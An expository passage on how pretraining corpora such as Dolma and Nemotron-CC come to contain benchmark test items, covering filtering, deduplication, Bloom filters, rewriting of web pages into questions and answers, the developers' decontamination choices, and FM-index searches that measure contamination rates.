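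The remaining rule, on final punctuation, affects multiple-choice questions the most. Soldaini and colleagues took it from C4 and left out C4's other rules, because models did better with this rule alone than with the full set. (Adding the Gopher rules helped further.) They describe it in two ways. In the body of the paper, it removes every paragraph that doesn't end in punctuation, which would strip the options from the quiz page and leave twenty questions without them. In the datasheet, it removes a whole document if more than half of its lines lack final punctuation. At least four in five lines on the quiz page lack it, so the entire page would be removed. Both outcomes are inferred from the wording, but in neither case would a question from a page laid out this way enter the corpus with its marked answer. Dolma drops C4's ban on curly brackets, but raw JSON should be no more likely to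 get through than it was in C4, since its lines rarely end in a full stop.

Last, the team removed repeated paragraphs, 18.7% of the total, across the whole web part. If a hundred sites quote a question in identical words on its own line, about one copy should remain. A copy numbered "12." counts as a different paragraph, so it also stays.

Test items are therefore most likely to survive intact when someone has written them out as prose, such as a worked solution that ends "The drops come from the air around the glass."

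The team filtered Reddit by different rules, dropping comments with fewer than 500 characters or fewer than three votes. They also tried joining comments into threads, but models trained on separate pieces scored better, so every post and every comment is its own document. A homework question and the reply that solves it therefore appear in unrelated places in Dolma's training data.

### The Bloom filter

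For all three kinds of deduplication, Soldaini and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which texts a program has already met. It is a row of *m* bits, all set to 0 at first. To add a paragraph, the program applies *k* hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new paragraph, it computes the positions again. If any of the bits is still 0, the paragraph is definitely new. If all of them are 1, it is probably a repeat, although other paragraphs may have set the same bits by chance. After *n* paragraphs, the probability of such a false alarm is about

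(1 − exp(−*kn*/*m*))ᵏ.

A Bloom filter with ten bits per paragraph and seven hash functions has a false positive rate of about 0.8%. The filter stores no text, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the corpus.

The same filter can flag test items in the corpus. The user first loads the test items into the filter and then checks the corpus against it. Each match indicates a paragraph identical to a test item. The filter catches every exact copy, but it misses a question if even one comma has changed. Very short test items produce irrelevant matches, because a line such as "the ice" appears on many pages unrelated to the test.

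The Dolma team used the filter this way to protect the test texts in *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text and contains no questions. To avoid chance matches, the team flagged only paragraphs longer than 13 tokens (roughly words here). They removed the flagged paragraphs, 0.003% of the data, from versions 1.0 and 1.5 but did not decontaminate version 1.6. Before training their model OLMo-1B, they removed every document with a flagged paragraph, at most 0.02% of the total.

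### Test sets found in version 1.6

For question-and-answer tests, Soldaini and colleagues searched without removing anything. They used WIMBD, a program for searching and counting text in large corpora, to look for the test sets in PromptSource, a library that turns public datasets into prompts. Six were in Dolma in full:

- the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to,
- COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event,
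- SICK and Task 1 of the SemEval-2014 competition, which compare pairs of sentences, and
- AX and AXb, the diagnostic parts of the test collections GLUE and SuperGLUE.

These benchmarks amount to about four distinct sets of items, because the SemEval task used SICK and AXb reuses the sentences of AX. Four more benchmarks had over 90% of their test items in Dolma: HumanEval, the word-meaning test WiC, the sentence-pair test SNLI, and e-SNLI, which is SNLI with written explanations. The percentages count test items whose text appears in a Dolma document. Soldaini and colleagues don't report how often the right answers appeared too.

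Many of the copies were in the code part, because people keep copies of test sets in public GitHub repositories. Dodge and colleagues had found no uploaded test questions with their answers in C4, which contains almost no code. Adding code, which makes up 13% of the tokens, apparently brought in whole datasets. The team had filtered out JSON and CSV files, the usual formats for data, so the surviving copies must be in other formats such as plain text. HumanEval's problems are Python functions, so they can be copied without a data file.

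The team stopped using the copied tests instead of deleting the copies from the corpus. They had built Dolma by training small models, with 1.2 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens each, and keeping the filters that raised the models' scores. They wanted to measure those scores on tests that the corpus didn't contain, and settled on eight: the easy and hard parts of ARC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SciQ and WinoGrande.

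This protects the team's own comparisons, but anyone who trains on version 1.6 and tests on COPA or HumanEval has to find and remove the copies first. The suite also covers less, and Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully measure what code adds to the corpus. When they chose the filters for code, they still cited lower perplexity on HumanEval, a contaminated test, as part of the evidence. Copies of HumanEval in the training text could partly explain the lower perplexity.

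"Clean" also rules out only copied items. BoolQ pairs its questions with paragraphs from Wikipedia, all of which Dolma includes. Many HellaSwag items come from the how-to site WikiHow, and the right answer is the text that follows in the article. If Common Crawl includes that article, a model may have trained on the passage and its true continuation, while the three wrong endings are nowhere in the corpus.

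### What the mix of sources does for fit to varied text

Magnusson and colleagues compared Dolma with five other corpora using Paloma, which samples text from 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums, academic fields and programming languages. They trained six models with a billion parameters, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. Dolma, the Pile and RedPajama (an imitation of the training text of Meta's LLaMA model) mix several kinds of source, while C4, RefinedWeb and the English part of mC4 come from Common Crawl alone. To make the comparison fair, they used the same tokenizer and training settings throughout and removed every training document that shared a long enough paragraph with Paloma's non-code text.

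The three models trained on mixed corpora had clearly lower perplexity overall. The web-only models did reasonably well on most domains and failed badly on a few. The C4 model's perplexity reached 391,171 on RedPajama's research papers. A model that guessed evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary would score about 50,000, so the C4 model was giving high probabilities to the wrong tokens. The same model scored 14 on Dolma's research papers, which are plain text, while RedPajama's keep their LaTeX markup. C4 excludes text with curly brackets, which LaTeX uses constantly. This likely explains the difference, though Magnusson and colleagues suggest only in general terms that a filter had removed some kinds of text completely. The RefinedWeb model failed similarly on a programming language for music, with a perplexity of 21,652.

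The overall average favors models trained on mixed corpora, because most of Paloma's domains come from outside Common Crawl, and over 200 of them use text held out from Dolma. The Dolma model nearly matched the Pile model, although a far larger share of its training text came from the web.

A small amount of a source may be enough for a model to do well on similar text. Soldaini and colleagues trained models on four mixes of Dolma's sources and tested them on academic papers and code. Papers and encyclopedia text made up 4.9% of one mix and 24.2% of another, but the two models did almost equally well on papers. The model trained only on web text did worse on papers and much worse on code.

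A source can also improve scores on tests that don't resemble it. In another experiment, the team trained models on C4 with 0%, 5% or 15% code added. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the models got 0%, 8.8% and 10.1% of items right, respectively. None of them could solve GSM8K problems directly, even after training on its training set. When they could answer by writing short Python programs, they scored 11.8, 14.2 and 14.7.

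However, a model that fits a kind of text better doesn't necessarily get better test scores. In a preliminary analysis, Magnusson and colleagues found that low perplexity on some Paloma sources was associated with high scores on certain tasks, but low perplexity on other sources was associated with low scores.

### Version 1.7 and the arrival of task data

Version 1.7, from April 2024, is smaller, with 2.3085 trillion tokens. The recommended training mix has 1.7 trillion tokens, including half of the Common Crawl part and two passes through Wikipedia. Soldaini and colleagues added RefinedWeb, news pages, web pages cited in Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, LaTeX papers and two collections of mathematical text, and replaced The Stack with another collection of GitHub code. The newest source ends in October 2023.

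Ai2 also added Flan, Google's collection of public datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. Flan has 16.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the mix. It contains the training examples of many benchmarks and sometimes their validation examples, so from this version on, Dolma includes benchmark material by design. *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), Ai2's announcement of the model trained on this version, says the team chose Flan and several other additions to improve performance on tasks that need specialised knowledge or complex reasoning.

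The announcement also describes a looser form of deduplication, which scores each web paragraph by the share of its 13-grams that also occur elsewhere in the web text. The team removed documents whose average score was above 0.3, then any remaining paragraph that scored above 0.8. This removed 48% of the tokens in the Common Crawl part. The method can catch the numbered quiz question that exact matching missed. With "12." in front, the question about the glass has 23 words and eleven 13-grams, ten of which also occur in the unnumbered version. Its score is 0.91, which is high enough for removal.

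The first stage of training used the whole mix, and the second used 50 billion tokens of selected text, including all of Flan. A single pass through Flan would fill about a third of the second stage. The finished model scored 52 on MMLU, 24 points more than its predecessor. Ai2 attributes the gain to the combination of new data, two-stage training and changes to the model's design, so readers can't tell how much Flan contributed. Neither the announcement nor the dataset card mentions any decontamination of version 1.7.

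For the next models, OLMo 2, the institute stopped using its own web text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the pretraining mix as web pages from DCLM-baseline, GitHub code, and five specialised sources from Dolma 1.7, including Wikipedia and the research papers. The list does not include Reddit, Gutenberg or Flan.

### Dolma 3

Dolma 3 is the corpus of Olmo 3, a family of models from late 2025. According to Ai2's dataset card, it starts from a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens drawn from this pool. For each source, dividing its tokens in the mix by its tokens in the pool gives the average number of passes through it.

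| Source | Pool (billions of tokens) | Mix (billions of tokens) | Share of mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| GitHub code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| FineMath | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| LaTeX papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The Pile repeats Wikipedia three times, while the Dolma mix leaves out about a third of it. Some SQuAD passages are therefore missing too, unless another website has copied them.

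Benchmarks influenced these proportions directly. The developers trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes, measured how well each predicted the correct answers to a set of benchmark questions, and used the results to estimate the best mix. The chosen mix favours science, mathematics and software among the web pages and Python among the code.

The treatment of duplicates is also new. Three rounds of deduplication cut the web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The last round targets repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. Most test questions are shorter than that, so one quoted on two otherwise different pages stays on both. The developers then reintroduced some repetition by letting the pages that a classifier scored highest appear up to seven times. Like DCLM-baseline's classifier, this one was trained on instruction data and simple explanations from Reddit, but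 the developers also added chatbot conversations.

The web pages and PDFs run to December 2024, so they could include SWE-bench and the 2024 AIME, but not the 2025 AIME. A later stage of training, called midtraining, uses another 100 billion tokens. Of these, 5% come from a crawl of scientific and educational sites that ended in June 2025, so they could include the 2025 AIME.

The developers saved task data for the stages after pretraining. They say there is too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens, and that it affects test scores so strongly that it would make other sources harder to compare. Flan makes up 5% of the midtraining mix, and question-and-answer pairs from Nemotron-CC make up another 5%. The mix also includes multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from Reddit threads, and reading questions, based on Wikipedia passages, that imitate existing tests. For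 one mathematics set, the developers generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions.

The developers concentrated decontamination on midtraining and on a final stage with long documents, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. Their tool, decon, searches for n-grams shared with any benchmark in their evaluation suite. They removed matches with the benchmarks' training examples as well as test items, since they score some benchmarks on both. Much of the overlap was in existing datasets such as Flan and Nemotron, often as a complete validation or test set with the original fields inserted into a template. For DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, they removed over 60,000 training examples. DROP's test set is secret, so developers usually score models on its validation set,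 which Flan also included.

This reverses the approach of version 1.6, for which Soldaini and colleagues left the training text unchanged and dropped the contaminated benchmarks. The Olmo 3 developers use 43 benchmarks, including HumanEval, and remove benchmark overlap from the text used in the last stages of training. They also set aside four benchmarks that they didn't run until the models were finished. One of these, DeepMind's mathematics problems, is also in the Pile.

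The 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text did not get the same treatment. FineMath's makers had already removed matches with GSM8K and MMLU, but *Olmo 3* describes no search for benchmark matches in the web pages or the code, where Dolma 1.6 contained most of HumanEval. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched a 1% sample of the pretraining and midtraining text for reworded benchmark questions.

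## Nemotron-CC: filtered and rewritten web pages

Nemotron-CC is an English corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens that NVIDIA made entirely from Common Crawl. About 4.4 trillion tokens are original web text, and a language model produced the other 1.9 trillion by rewriting some of the same pages. Su and colleagues wanted enough distinct text for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline discard about 90% of the web text they start from, so a run that long on either corpus would repeat its pages many times. Earlier research found that repetition helps less and less after about four passes.

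Unlike the Pile and Dolma, Nemotron-CC has no separate collections of code, books or research papers, so developers who train on it take those from other datasets. In NVIDIA's tests, these other datasets made up 27% of the training mix: 9% books and patents, 9% papers, 5% code, 3% conversations and 1% Wikipedia. A search of Nemotron-CC therefore covers only part of a model's training data. For example, many of the copied test sets in Dolma were in its code, and a code dataset used alongside Nemotron-CC could contain such copies too.

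The 99 snapshots run from May 2013 to July 2024. They are recent enough to include SWE-bench and the 2024 AIME papers.

### How NVIDIA chose the pages

Su and colleagues removed near-duplicate pages across all the snapshots, whereas FineWeb was deduplicated one snapshot at a time. A quiz page that stayed online for ten years should therefore appear about once in Nemotron-CC. The team also deleted passages repeated word for word, but only within smaller portions of the data, so a test question quoted on many pages can still occur several times.

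Three quality classifiers then scored every page. Two were trained on ratings of educational value, like FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but their ratings came from the language models Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B. The third was DCLM-baseline's classifier. Each classifier ranked the pages and divided them into 20 buckets, numbered 0 to 19, with about 5% of the pages in each. A page's final score is the highest of its three numbers, so a page that scores 3, 6 and 19 goes into bucket 19.

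The team then grouped the 20 buckets into five quality levels by their effect on nine benchmark tasks. To measure each bucket's effect, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% of the way through training and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from that bucket.

| Level | Buckets | Original text (billions of tokens) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% |
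| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% |

Su and colleagues also used rules from C4 and Gopher, along with a filter that compares pages with Wikipedia and books. They exempted pages that the classifiers rated highly, after finding that these filters removed 18% of the high-quality text in a sample of 13 snapshots.

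### Whether the selection favours test-like text

Because each page gets the highest of its three scores, it needs a high score from only one classifier to reach the top bucket. A page of quiz questions may score poorly as educational prose on two of them and still get there because it resembles the instruction data used to train DCLM's classifier. This is an inference, since Su and colleagues didn't count quiz pages. They did compare the websites preferred by DCLM's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's in one snapshot from 2021, though they left FineWeb-Edu's out of the final set for licensing reasons. Only 10% of the pages that either classifier chose were chosen by both. The question site Answers.com was among the top 20 sites for each, and the flashcard site Brainscape was in the top 20 for FineWeb-Edu's. The homework-help site 24HourAnswers was in the top thousand for both.

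The bucket experiment used benchmark scores directly, but it probably changed little. Each of the five levels consists of neighbouring buckets, so the scores affected where the team set the boundaries between levels but didn't change how the classifiers ranked the pages. Bucket 19 scored much higher than the rest, while buckets 12 to 18 were nearly equal.

Exempting high-quality pages from the rules had a clearer effect. With the rules applied to every page, a model scored 54.1 on MMLU and averaged 60.9 on eight other tests. With this exemption, the MMLU score rose to 57.5 and the other average fell slightly to 60.6. The gain appeared only on MMLU, so the exemption may have restored multiple-choice questions that rules like C4's break up. However, Su and colleagues didn't examine what the exempted text contained, and they trained only one model for each setting.

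*MultiSynt/MT* gives more direct evidence that the high-quality pages are close to benchmarks in subject and style. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million of these pages into 36 other languages, then used embeddings, numerical representations that place similar texts close together, to find the documents nearest to benchmark questions. For most benchmarks, more of the nearest documents came from the translated pages than from HPLT 2.0, a corpus of web pages originally written in those languages.

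The difference was largest for the Spanish version of ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The team sorted the Spanish documents from both corpora into 2,000 clusters. On average, translated pages made up 72% of a cluster that contained an ARC question and 47% of one that didn't. Many of the benchmarks are translations from English, which may explain part of their closeness to the translated pages.

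### Rewriting pages as questions and answers

Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, to rewrite pages from the top and bottom quality levels. They rewrote low-quality pages to remove noise and errors, and high-quality pages to get additional distinct text from the same facts. They lacked the time and computing power to rewrite the levels in between.

| Source | Kind of rewriting | Result (billions of tokens) |
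|---|---|---|
| High | Questions and answers | 499.5 |
| High | Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 372.9 |
| High | Facts rewritten as textbook-like prose | 303.6 |
| High | List of key facts | 203.2 |
| High | Condensed version | 157.6 |
| Low | Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 336.3 |

To generate questions and answers, the team split each page into segments short enough that each segment and the instructions together fit into 1,000 tokens. The team asked the model to write and answer up to eight questions about the facts in each segment, and suggested forms including yes/no, open-ended, multiple-choice, reading comprehension and problem-solving questions. It then shuffled the pairs, kept a number that depended on the segment's length, and added them to the end of the segment.

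The 499.5 billion tokens therefore appear to include the source text as well as the questions and answers. The source pages came to 451.3 billion tokens, so if Su and colleagues kept every segment, the questions and answers make up only about 48 billion tokens, or a tenth of the total. The share is higher if they discarded many segments, but they don't report the split. They also didn't check whether the rewritten text was accurate, so some of the answers are probably wrong.

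The question about the glass of ice water shows what this process can do to a test item. Suppose a revision site prints it with its four options, the answer and a line of explanation. From that segment, the model might write:

*Question: Why does a cold drink with a lid on it become wet on the outside? A) The lid is melting B) Moisture from the air collects there C) The drink is leaking. Answer: B) Moisture from the air collects there.*

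This is a semantic duplicate of the test item, with its answer, and a search for shared 13-grams would not connect the two. Now suppose the page is about tides and contains no test item. The model might write:

*Question: How many high tides do most coasts have each day? A) One B) Two C) Four D) Six. Answer: B) Two.*

Training on this pair gives a model practice with the format of a short factual question, lettered options, and an answer that repeats the letter and the text, but teaches it nothing about condensation. An encyclopedia page on condensation is between the two cases because it could prompt the question about the cold drink without containing the test item.

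A page at the high quality level can appear in the corpus in six forms, the original and five rewritings. An n-gram filter used to decontaminate the finished corpus would find the revision site's original page and the question-and-answer version, which still has the original segment attached. It might miss the other four versions, which express the same content in new words. Filtering the pages before rewriting them would avoid this problem.

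Mistral NeMo's own training text is another possible source of test questions. If that text included a benchmark, the model might reproduce a memorized test question when given a page on the same subject. The instruction to write questions about facts in the page makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Benchmark gains

To compare corpora, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, changing only the 73% of the mix that came from Common Crawl. They tested the full Nemotron-CC corpus and a high-quality subset of 1.1 trillion tokens, made up of the original pages from the top quality level and the question-and-answer text.

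| Web text | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | RACE | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 38.0 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-baseline | 53.4 | 44.1 | 47.0 | 76.3 | 36.5 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 53.0 | 47.7 | 50.7 | 75.9 | 37.9 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 59.0 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 76.6 | 36.4 | 60.1 |

Models trained on the full corpus score about the same on MMLU as models trained on DCLM-baseline, and the corpus has about four times as much distinct original text. Models trained on the high-quality part score 5.6 points higher than those trained on DCLM-baseline on MMLU and 11.7 points higher on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, but hardly differ on HellaSwag.

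Practice with short factual questions could explain this pattern, but the RACE result doesn't fit. The high-quality part scored slightly lower on RACE than DCLM-baseline, even though RACE's layout, English exam passages with multiple-choice questions about them, is close to that of the question-and-answer text.

Two other experiments help show how much the rewriting contributed. The first started with a mix that repeated high-quality pages eight times. Replacing four of the repeats with all five kinds of rewritten text raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7. ARC-Easy rose by 2.5 points and OpenBookQA, another school science test, by 2.2, but MMLU rose by only 0.2. In the second experiment, a model trained on original pages that the three classifiers rated highly, taken from 13 snapshots and with no rewritten text, scored 56.4 on MMLU. Better selection and extraction of pages may therefore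 account for half or more of the gain over DCLM-baseline. The comparison is rough because the runs also differed in how many snapshots they used and how strictly they selected pages. No experiment tested the question-and-answer text alone.

The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained for the same number of tokens. The team's model scored 70.3 on MMLU against Llama's 65.3, and 58.1 on ARC-Challenge against 55.0. It scored slightly lower than Llama on six of the ten tests. Its advantage was mostly on exam questions, which the selection and rewriting might be expected to help with.

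### NVIDIA's reasons for not decontaminating

Su and colleagues say they did not decontaminate Nemotron-CC. They say researchers haven't agreed on the best method and the effect of contamination is uncertain, especially for large models with long training runs. They add that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline were also released without decontamination and that Llama 3.1 was trained on contaminated data. They also cite a test by DCLM-baseline's developers in which removing text that matched MMLU didn't lower the score.

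The lack of an agreed method is a weak reason to do nothing. The team could have published a list of matching pages and let each user decide what to remove. The comparison with other corpora is partly convincing, because a ranking is less misleading when all the corpora have the same flaw. But Su and colleagues didn't measure whether they have it to a similar degree. Nemotron-CC also has a source of overlap that the other two lack, which is model rewrites of pages that contain benchmark items. A test on DCLM-baseline can't show the effect of these rewrites, because that corpus contains no generated questions.

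Su and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may vary with model size and training length, and they invite others to study it using the public corpus.

### A search of the high-quality pages

In the closest direct check, Idahl and colleagues searched 155 million English pages for 32 benchmarks before translating them. The pages are a random sample of the original text at the high level and contain about 100 billion tokens, a little under a fifth of that level.

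They used NVIDIA's own decontamination software, which collects every run of 8 to 13 words from a benchmark's test items and looks for these in the pages. It ignores runs that occur ten or more times in the corpus, since most of those are common phrases. A page with a rarer match counts as contaminated. The search flagged 34,969 pages, or about 0.02% of the sample. (The paper prints 0.0002%, which is the fraction with a percent sign added.)

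| Benchmark | Flagged pages | Used in the training comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 23,275 | No |
| MT-Bench (chat prompts) | 3,127 | No |
| HellaSwag | 3,034 | Yes |
| MMLU | 2,841 | No |
| MATH | 1,065 | No |
| Belebele (multilingual reading test) | 513 | No |
| ARC-Easy | 157 | Yes |
| ARC-Challenge | 109 | Yes |
| HumanEval | 20 | No |
| GSM8K | 11 | No |
| PIQA | 2 | Yes |
| OpenBookQA | 1 | Yes |
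| CommonsenseQA, COPA, GPQA, AIME 2025 | 0 | No |

These figures count web pages rather than affected test items. The BoolQ set used in the search has 3,270 questions, about a seventh of the number of pages flagged. Websites often copy and quote BoolQ's Wikipedia paragraphs, so most of these matches are probably passage overlap. HellaSwag matches may be more serious, because the source articles include the correct endings. Eight words is a short run, so some MMLU matches will be pages that quote the same historical document or definition as a question.

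The search can also miss copied questions. If ten pages in the sample quote a test item in the same words, the software treats the wording as a common phrase and ignores it, so the search is most likely to miss the most widely copied questions. The sample contains only original pages, so the search didn't cover any of the generated questions.

Idahl and colleagues then trained two models with 0.6 billion parameters on the English sample, one with the flagged pages and one without. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, about one pass through the sample. Neither model consistently outscored the other during training across ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA.

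This is reassuring for the team, who wanted to make sure that contamination didn't explain the good results of their translated corpus, but it is weaker evidence about Nemotron-CC in general. The five tests account for 3,303 of the flagged matches, nearly all for HellaSwag, and the comparison left out BoolQ and MMLU. A model this small that reads each page about once is also unlikely to memorise much. A larger model that makes several passes through the high-quality pages and their rewritten versions could behave differently.

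### Later versions

NVIDIA released Nemotron-CC v2 in August 2025. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the report on the model trained with it, v2 adds eight snapshots, processed in the same way, and uses a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for most of the new rewriting. The snapshots run to March 2025, so this version could contain the 2025 AIME problems.

The question-and-answer part grew the most. NVIDIA's dataset card, *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, lists 692.9 billion tokens of English pairs and another 558.2 billion translated from those pairs into 15 languages. Together they make up 21% of the corpus, up from 8% in the first version. If an English pair is a reworded test item, translation can produce 15 more copies that an English search won't find.

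Version 2.1 followed in December 2025. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it adds three snapshots, which extend the corpus to June 2025, and pages translated into English from nine other languages. The largest addition is 2.1 trillion tokens of rewritten text from the medium-high level, which the first version did not rewrite. The descriptions of versions 2 and 2.1 include no decontamination step.

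NVIDIA did decontaminate a related dataset, Nemotron-CC-Math, which contains 133 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. To build it, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) took the pages' addresses from earlier datasets, including FineMath, and fetched the original HTML again from 98 snapshots. They then used a text-based browser and a language model to recover the equations, which ordinary extraction programs often lose. Copied mathematics problems are therefore probably more complete in this dataset than in the main corpus, where the extraction program may have dropped a formula the question depends on.

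To remove such problems, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues computed embeddings for every page and for the questions and answers of four benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, MATH and GSM8K. They deleted any page whose similarity to a question or answer was above 0.9, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. In principle, this can catch a reworded question that shares no long n-gram with the original.

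The filter removed less than 0.002% of the pages, or at most about 2,000 of 101 million. One reason is that the makers of most of the earlier datasets had already decontaminated them. Another may be that each embedding represents a whole page, so a long worksheet with a test question in the middle might not score high, although a page consisting only of that question would. The team also reports gains on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, which the filter didn't cover.

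Other NVIDIA datasets resemble benchmarks more closely. The August 2025 release included 81.6 billion tokens of questions and answers in the style of MMLU. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a newer collection of questions, which a model wrote by imitating the subject, difficulty and answer format of training examples from many public benchmarks. The developers did not use the test sets for this. In a trial on a partly trained model, adding the collection raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9 and the score on MMLU-Pro from 64.8 to 66.6. If the generated questions contain no test items, these gains come from practice with similar questions and the knowledge in them.

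The same report describes legal data that is closer to the tests. The developers turned CaseHOLD into multiple-choice questions and generated others from the contracts in CUAD. With this data, the average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tests that includes tasks based on CUAD, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. The developers don't mention leaving out the contracts that LegalBench uses, so part of the gain could come from clauses that appear in both the training data and the benchmark.

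Developers still train on the first version of Nemotron-CC. The training mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes two passes through the 499.5 billion tokens of questions and answers, which make up nearly a third of the text it takes from the corpus. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes 2.8 trillion tokens of text machine-translated into 22 Indian languages, mainly from Nemotron-CC. Any test item in the English pages can pass into these translations and into those of Idahl and colleagues, who released their corpus without decontamination. Both teams linked each translation to its English source, so users can search the English text for test questions and remove the matching translations.

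## Exact copies of test questions: searching the corpora

Scanning terabytes of text for every test question would be too slow, so researchers first build an index, a data structure that lets a program go almost directly to the places where a phrase occurs.

### Early searches

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) introduced WIMBD, the program that the Dolma team also used, in *What's In My Big Data?* They searched the Pile, C4, RedPajama and OSCAR, another web corpus, for 82 test sets. They counted an item as contaminated if a single document contained all its input fields, such as both sentences of a sentence pair, in any order. They didn't look for the answers. They chose only tests with at least two input fields, because two fields rarely end up in the same document by chance.

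Fifteen of the 82 test sets had at least 5% of their items in one or more of the four corpora. RedPajama was the worst affected, with over half the items of eight test sets and every item of COPA. The Pile had lower rates, but it contained parts of the Winograd Schema Challenge, WiC and AESLC. AESLC is built from the Enron emails, which are one of the Pile's sources.

In the same year, the CONDA workshop asked researchers to submit evidence of contamination to a public database. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) summarises 566 entries from 23 contributors. It counts 30 cases of contamination for the Pile and 35 for C4, but these totals are a poor guide to which corpus is worse, because the contributors used different methods and any overlap above 0% counts as a case. The Pile's list includes the programming tests HumanEval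 and MBPP, which appeared in 2021, after EleutherAI had released the corpus, so those matches must come from similar code that already existed.

### How an FM-index finds a phrase

The largest search so far uses an FM-index, a structure from 2000 that biologists often use to search DNA sequences. It relies on an alphabetical list of all the endings of a text. For the word "banana", with # marking the end, the list is:

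| Row | Ending | Starts at letter | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | 7 | a |
| 2 | a# | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana# | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana# | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana# | 1 | # |
| 6 | na# | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana# | 3 | a |

Every place where a phrase occurs is the start of an ending, and endings that start alike are next to each other. All occurrences of a phrase therefore form one block of rows. To find the block for "ana", the program works backwards from the last letter:

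1. The endings that start with "a" are in rows 2 to 4.
2. The letters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. These are the first and second n in the last column. Each letter's occurrences keep the same order in the last column as in the sorted list, so they correspond to the first and second endings that start with n, in rows 6 and 7.
3. The letters before those endings are both a, the second and third a in the last column. They correspond to the second and third endings that start with a, in rows 3 and 4.

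The final block has two rows, so "ana" occurs twice, starting at letters 4 and 2.

At each step, the program only needs the number of times a letter occurs in the last column above a certain row. The index can therefore store that column in compressed form and leave out the endings. It can also leave out the original text, which can be rebuilt from the column. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not the length of the text.

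In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such an index for the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, 46 terabytes in all. They stored only every 32nd starting position, since the program can compute the others. The index is 44% of the size of the text, whereas an earlier index that stored every position was six times the size of the text. Building it took 50 days on one machine. Counting a 50-character phrase takes about 0.4 seconds in the Pile and 1.7 seconds in DCLM-baseline.

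### Clean, suspicious and dirty items

For each test item, Xu and colleagues took a 50-character substring starting at every word, as long as 50 characters remained. They then calculated the share of these substrings that occur somewhere in the corpus:

η = substrings found at least once / all substrings of the item.

An item is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. A benchmark's dirty rate is the percentage of its items that are dirty.

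An item of about 47 words has 40 substrings. It is dirty if the corpus contains at least 32 of them, suspicious if it contains 8 to 31, and clean if it contains 7 or fewer. If the corpus has an exact copy of the item, all 40 match. If a website has changed one word in the middle of the question, every substring that includes that word fails to match. At six characters per word, including the space, about nine substrings fail, so the score falls to 31 out of 40, or 77.5%, and the item is suspicious instead of dirty.

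A small edit breaks a larger share of the substrings in a short item. The question about the glass of ice water has 13 substrings, and changing "stands" to "sits" breaks seven, which leaves 46% of them intact.

The measure can also produce false positives. Each substring may come from a different document, so an item made up of common phrases could be counted as dirty even if no page contains the whole question.

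### Results for 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues searched for the test items of 24 benchmarks, sampling 1,000 items from any test set larger than that. They searched for each item's question or, for reading tests, its passage. The table gives the dirty rates of 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% |
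| ARC-Challenge | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
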